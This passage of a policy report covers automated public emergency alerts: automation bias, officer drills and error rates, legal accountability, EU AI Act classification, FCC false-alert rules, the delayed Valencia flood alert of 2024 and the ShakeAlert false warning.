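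Hiding uncertain results is risky. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding an AI system's less certain outputs reduced the harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more real cases. An officer could similarly take a blank screen to mean there is no flood. The software should instead show the readings and label the result undecided.

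#### Practice with rare errors

People find it harder to stay alert to mistakes when a machine is nearly always right. An earlier review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one proposal in 50 is false and an officer sees one proposal a week, the officer will see a false one about once a year.

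Drills can make officers more familiar with these errors. They should include a stuck gauge, an alert for the wrong coast and a translation that omits an instruction. They should also include true alerts that look strange, such as a sudden rise in river level on a dry day after a dam fails upstream, because officers who practise only on false alerts may learn to block anything unusual.

#### Manageable workload

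A forecaster can manually maintain about four or five storm outlines at once. According to Karstens and colleagues, this is enough for about 93 to 97 per cent of the busiest moments for tornado warnings in a forecast office's area. A system that also tracks weaker storms can easily require more outlines than that. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* reports that automated guidance helped forecasters cope in the 2014 trial.

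*Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) describes a slider that let forecasters hide storms with low or high probabilities. Hiding storms reduces clutter on the screen, but a hidden storm can grow. The software should show it again as soon as its probability rises, and call a second officer when the queue becomes too long for one.

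#### Measured performance

An agency can estimate c, w and D by giving its officers a mix of true and false proposals and timing their decisions. It needs many true cases, because wrongful blocks should be rare. If officers block 1 per cent of true alerts, a test with 100 true cases has a 37 per cent chance of showing no wrongful blocks, and a test with 300 has a 5 per cent chance. Few officers could complete that many cases, but the agency can combine results from all its staff over several years of drills.

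If half the test cases are false, officers will be more suspicious than on an ordinary night, and the test may overestimate both c and w. Adding a few test cases to a long, realistic session gives a better estimate but takes more staff time.

The agency can then use the results to decide which alerts need review. If its officers block 5 per cent of true alerts instead of 1 per cent, the break-even point in the earlier example falls from 73 to 42 per cent. Until training reduces that error rate, the agency should send alerts above 42 per cent without waiting for approval.

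## Legal duties and accountability for wrong, late and missing alerts

An agency that lets software send alerts without approval is still accountable for them. Other people and organisations in the alert chain are accountable too, and failures are hardest to resolve when each of them thinks the duty was someone else's.

### Four duties and who holds them

The duty to warn requires an alert when a hazard meets the trigger rule. The duty to operate competently covers staffing, training, testing and maintenance. Anyone who discovers a wrong, late or missing alert should report it to the people who can correct it. Someone must then explain the failure and, where the law provides for it, accept a penalty or pay compensation.

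Laws differ between countries, but a typical division looks like this:

| | Warn | Operate competently | Report an error | Answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Decides and sends | Trains staff and tests the system | Tells the public and the regulator | Explains publicly; may owe compensation |
| Duty officer | Applies the rule or calls someone who can | Stays in practice | Tells a supervisor at once | May face discipline |
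| Software supplier | Usually has no direct duty to the public | Delivers what the contract promises | Tells every customer about a fault | Answers under the contract |
| Network | Carries the alerts it has agreed to carry | Maintains its equipment | Reports rejected messages | Answers to the regulator |
| Elected official | Orders an evacuation where the law requires it | Appoints qualified people and funds them | Discloses what they knew and did | Answers to voters, the legislature and sometimes a court |

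Officials often have the power to warn without a duty to do so. When a plan uses the words "may include", as Kerr County's does, it's hard to hold anyone responsible for a missed alert, because the plan allowed officials not to send one.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats alert systems as high-risk

The EU's AI Act gives developers and users of high-risk AI systems extra duties. Its Annex III lists the high-risk uses and does not name public alerts, but it does include two closely related uses, safety components of critical infrastructure and the dispatch of emergency services.

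The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give the most detailed interpretation of both. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

#### Critical infrastructure

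This category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the draft, an AI system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. Systems that merely inform or support staff are outside the category.

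Most alert software fails the first condition because it protects people rather than infrastructure. A flood alert, for example, protects the people beside a river but not the water mains. A mobile network can count as critical digital infrastructure, but the draft excludes software that only passes messages along.

The draft leaves some doubt, however. The Act says the category exists because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale, and the failure of a tsunami alert could do the same. The examples are also broader than the test. The European Commission classes a translation tool for traffic control staff and drivers as high-risk because it contributes to safe transport, although it doesn't physically protect a road. A road authority's software that warns drivers away from a flooded tunnel seems at least as close to the category.

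#### Emergency dispatch

The second category covers software that evaluates emergency calls, or that dispatches or prioritises police, fire and medical services. On alerts, the draft treats software that detects a situation requiring emergency services as high-risk only if its purpose includes deciding when or where to send them. The draft excludes general forecasting, including weather and seismic monitoring, from the category.

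| System | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Flood model that only warns the public | Not high-risk |
| Wildfire model that recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Weather model that helps a commander position crews in advance | In the category but exempt, because its work is preparatory and people confirm the result |
| Software that sorts emergency calls to find where a flood has started | High-risk |
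| One system that warns residents and sends rescue boats | Probably high-risk as a whole |

The last row follows from a rule that linked components count as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. An agency's alert software could therefore be classed as high-risk if the agency connects it to dispatch.

The draft also says that emergency first response services may include disaster forecasting centres and organisations that carry out evacuations. A lawyer could argue that software that calls up an evacuation team is dispatching an emergency service, even if its main output is a public warning.

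The classification depends on the system's purpose, so adding a duty officer doesn't change it. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory.

#### Human oversight and the application dates

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, interpret its results, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works.

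The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. Its only two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification. Even if an earthquake system came under the Act, it could therefore send alerts in seconds, provided trained staff monitored it and could shut it down.

Article 14 applies from the same postponed dates as the logging rules. For the uses in Annex III, it applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as radio equipment, it applies from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

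If the final guidelines keep the draft's approach, most software that only warns the public will not come under Article 14. An agency can still write Article 14's requirements into its contracts, and probably should, since a false or missing alert does the same harm whatever the software's legal class.

### US rules on reporting and correcting false alerts

After Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, the FCC adopted a rule requiring radio and television stations and other providers in the Emergency Alert System to email it within 24 hours of discovering that they have broadcast a false alert. Since 2021 the FCC has encouraged government agencies to report false alerts too, but has not required it.

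The stations that relay an alert therefore have the strictest duty, while the agency that made the mistake can choose whether to report it. The rule also doesn't cover false alerts sent only to phones, or alerts that should have been sent but weren't.

In *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2018), the FCC asked whether mobile operators should report false alerts and whether five minutes would be a suitable deadline. That deadline would be a poor choice if the same officer had to write both the report and the correction. An automatic copy of the correction could serve as the first report, with the details to follow the next day.

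The FCC also proposed that each state's emergency alert plan include procedures to prevent and correct false alerts. A plan might state how an agency prepares a live test, how it sends a correction over the channels that carried the mistake, and how often state officials and broadcasters meet to review both. Agencies could decline to share their procedures, and the plan would then note that they had declined. Because this was only a proposal, state plans may not now contain such procedures.

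The FCC noted that some phone users in Hawaii received neither the false alert nor the correction. It asked how to measure delivery and whether to set minimum standards for it.

The FCC opened a broad review of both alert systems in August 2025. Since then it has adopted the security rules for stations and proposed mandatory signatures and stricter phone targeting, but these measures add little to the duty to report mistakes.

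### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Floods on 29 October 2024 killed 233 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government sent a phone alert at 8:11 p.m. over ES-Alert, the national cell broadcast system. By then the Poyo ravine had overflowed into streets, garages and ground floors, according to Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026).

#### The sequence

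The most detailed official account comes from Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies. He testified in March 2026 to an inquiry by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After 2:00 | Officials declare emergency level 2 to call in the military, as flooding worsens in Utiel and Requena | Suárez's testimony |
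| About 5:10 | The emergency coordination committee starts work | Suárez's testimony |
| About 5:15 | Suárez proposes a mass phone message for Utiel, where people are stranded on roofs | Suárez's testimony |
| 5:38 | He proposes a second message, for people below the Forata dam | His handwritten text; the time comes from a deputy's question |
| 6:14 to 6:19 | Staff create a file with an agreed text | The file's metadata |
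| 6:38 | Staff email the text to the room that sends alerts | Suárez's testimony |
| 7:00 | The full committee reconnects after a break of about 45 minutes | Suárez's testimony |
| 8:11 | The alert goes out | Undisputed |

Suárez's text for the dam told people to go to high ground at once. A fire service official, José Miguel Basset, feared this could cause a stampede. The text agreed after 6 p.m. told people to stay at home and did not mention high ground.

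That text was ready 93 minutes before the alert. Technical staff had instructions not to send it without permission from the director of the flood plan. Suárez recalled that political appointees wanted to inform the mayors first and arranged a video call that no mayor managed to join. Officials also debated whether the director had the legal power to restrict people's movement. According to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*, the investigating judge found that a technician validated the alert in only 2 minutes and 35 seconds.

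From 7:54 p.m., José Manuel Cuenca, the regional president's chief of staff, messaged Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, to oppose confinement. A member of parliament read the messages out at a hearing of the Congreso de los Diputados. Infobae reports that Cuenca has said they were not binding orders. The final alert only advised people to avoid travel.

Staff also had trouble getting information to the committee. The region's emergency number received 19,821 calls that day, according to Onda Cero's *Macrocausa de la DANA*, and Suárez said there was no time to sort them for the committee. El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026) reports that fire crews had left their monitoring position at the Poyo ravine before 3 p.m. Emergency technicians testified that they had relied on the river authority, which was at the meeting, to report rising water. The authority's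 president acknowledged that he gave no warning, and its staff said that interpreting the data was the technicians' job.

#### The dispute over authority

Under the region's flood plan, the minister directs the emergency response but delegates this to the head of the regional emergency agency at levels 0 and 1, and takes over at level 2. Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's deputy, headed the agency.

Pradas and Argüeso each now argue that the other had the authority. Argüeso has asked an appeal court to declare that Pradas alone was in command once level 2 was in force and the committee had met. Pradas replies that officials declared level 2 area by area, that it did not cover the whole province until 7 p.m., and that she never had sole control of ES-Alert. These are defence arguments, reported in Europa Press' *Pradas reprocha a Argüeso que le quiera trasladar la "responsabilidad exclusiva"*. A forestry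 technician from the provincial fire service testified that Pradas led the meeting, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*.

On Pradas's reading, the authority to warn depended on place as well as time. If the first level 2 declaration covered Utiel, she was responsible for alerts there at 5:15, and Argüeso for alerts to towns still at a lower level. A flood can cross the boundary between those areas while officials are still discussing it. A safer rule would let either official send alerts until the second confirms the handover.

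#### The state of proceedings

Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, in the town of Catarroja, has led the criminal investigation since January 2025. Pradas and Argüeso are the only suspects, and the possible offences are negligent homicide and negligent injury. In Spain an investigating judge gathers evidence before any trial, so her conclusions are provisional. By late October 2026, 690 people had given statements and she had extended the investigation to 30 April 2027, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026).

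| Claim | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The alert was late and its content wrong | The investigating judge's view since February 2025 |
| Some deaths in the district of La Torre were avoidable | The judge sees "clear indications" of this; no trial has tested it |
| The late alert caused the deaths | Unproven; the regional high court has expressed doubts |
| The regional president, Carlos Mazón, was criminally responsible | The high court refused to investigate him |
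| Mazón gave false testimony to parliament | Prosecutors were studying it in September 2026 |

In an order quoted in La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025), the judge in the DANA case noted that many victims died at home, in garages or on the street. *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports her argument that an alert telling people in La Torre to go to upper floors could have saved lives. El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026) reports that prosecutors are considering whether Mazón gave false testimony.

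The judge had asked the high court to investigate Mazón because, as a member of the regional parliament, he was outside her jurisdiction. The court refused unanimously in March 2026 and again in April, holding that he was not a "guarantor", someone the criminal law obliges to prevent a particular harm (El Cronista, *El Tribunal Superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón*). According to El Español, the court also questioned the link between the alert and the deaths, and indicated that the judge would need evidence of that link for each victim.

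That evidence will be hard to find, because it has to show for each victim that an earlier alert would have reached the right place in time, with an instruction that would have saved them. According to Diari València, the judge thinks a message could have gone out at 5:20 p.m. telling people to move to higher floors. But Suárez says his proposal at that time was for Utiel, and that he wrote the instruction to seek high ground later, for the area below the dam. The 6:38 draft might have kept people off the roads, but it would not have told someone on a ground floor to go upstairs. When a deputy asked Suárez whether sending it would have saved lives, he said he could not know.

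The judge has twice refused to make the river authority's president a suspect, most recently in an order described in Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025). She is still trying to find out whom Cuenca wrote to that day and when. He deleted his messages, and US authorities have told her that WhatsApp doesn't keep the content of messages.

### Congress and the false ShakeAlert alert

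Investigators in Valencia can ask who held back the alert, but members of Congress had to ask about the ShakeAlert system itself after its false warning in December 2025, because no person had decided to send that warning.

Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the director of USGS six days after the alert. Besides asking about further verification, they asked why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards checked unusual readings, how USGS was working with state and local officials, and what criteria determined whether an alert went out.

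California's governor had linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs. In the first official response, a spokesman for the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, called that "deeply irresponsible" and described the cause as "purely technical", The New York Times reported. In its January 2026 explanation, USGS answered the members' first question in detail but gave less information about the safeguards.

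Describing the fault as "purely technical" doesn't settle who was responsible for it. People chose the minimum of four stations, allowed several stations to depend on one data link, and approved the software for public use. Their choices may have been reasonable given the evidence they had, but an inquiry has to question the people who made them. The letter contains no questions about who approved the software, what tests it had passed, whether anyone had warned of the weakness, or whether stricter checks would delay real alerts. It also gives no deadline for a reply.

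An agency can make these questions easier to answer by naming one official who approves each software version. The official would sign a short statement of the trigger rule, the test results, the known weaknesses and the expected rates of false and missed alerts. After an error, investigators could compare the statement with what happened.

### Investigation, discipline, liability and immunity

#### How penalties change the decision to warn

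Penalties can change an officer's threshold for sending an alert. Let f be the personal cost the officer expects after a false alert, and m the personal cost after a missed one. An officer who thought only of those costs would send the alert when

p > f / (f + m)

This has the same form as the agency's own threshold, which is 4.8 per cent with B at 20 and C at 1.

| Cost of a false alert (f) | Cost of a missed alert (m) | The officer sends above |
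|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

Penalties match the agency's aim only if the officer's penalty for a missed alert is 20 times the penalty for a false one. In practice, the false alert can easily bring the larger penalty, because everyone sees it, while a missed alert may leave no record. After a disaster like Valencia's, the threat of prosecution could push officers to warn of almost anything, as in the last row of the table. Most officers also care about the public, so the real effect of penalties is probably smaller than the table suggests.

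#### Four ways to respond to an error

| | Effect on candour | Effect on willingness to warn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame-free investigation | Strongest encouragement to speak | Little change | Victims may see nobody held responsible |
| Discipline | Staff may hide mistakes | Falls if only false alerts bring punishment | Can leave a faulty system in place |
| Civil liability | Lawyers may advise silence | Depends on which error costs more | Slow, and causation is hard to prove |
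| Immunity | Removes one reason to stay silent | Protects a cautious early alert | Reduces pressure to improve |

**Blame-free investigation** is standard in aviation, where international rules say the sole purpose of an accident inquiry is prevention. It suits alert errors because they often result from a combination of small mistakes by several people. Investigators in Ontario could trace the province's false nuclear alert almost minute by minute because staff described their own confusion, whereas the FCC could not question the officer who sent Hawaii's false alert.

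Criminal proceedings can make witnesses more guarded, because a suspect has a reason to say less. When a deputy asked Pradas whether she had any training in emergencies, she began by pointing out that a criminal investigation was open, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025). Suárez, who was not a suspect, read out his discarded drafts. This comparison is weak evidence because it involves only two witnesses.

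**Discipline** is fair when someone ignores a clear rule, fakes a check or hides an error. It does much less good when a tired officer confuses two nearly identical screens, because the next officer will face the same screens. An agency should judge a decision by the information the officer had at the time. Otherwise it will punish officers who correctly sent an alert for a 10 per cent chance of the hazard, since nine out of ten such alerts will be false.

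**Civil liability** can compensate victims and give an agency or supplier a financial reason to fix a known fault. It can also discourage agencies from issuing alerts, because a driver who crashes during a needless evacuation can point to the alert, while the family of someone who received no warning has to prove that a warning would have saved them. In Valencia, the regional government asked to join the criminal case as the party that could have to pay compensation if anyone convicted did not, but the judge refused in April 2025 because it was too soon (Pérez Pardo (2025), in *Judge Rejects Generalitat's Involvement in Dana Case*).

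In the United States, mobile operators that carry federal alerts and meet their obligations are not liable to subscribers for harm from an alert or from a failure to transmit one. This immunity encourages operators to join a voluntary system, but it also removes one reason to invest in reliable delivery. Regulators therefore have to enforce standards that subscribers can't enforce through lawsuits.

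A combination would work better than any one of these. An independent body would investigate serious false, late and missing alerts, and employers could not use staff statements to discipline anyone unless that person had acted recklessly or lied. Courts would still have the audit trail, so protecting the statements would not hide the facts. Officers who followed the trigger rule in good faith would have personal immunity for both sending and withholding an alert, while the agency would remain liable for poor training, unstaffed posts and faults it knew about. A supplier that concealed a fault from its customers would have no immunity.
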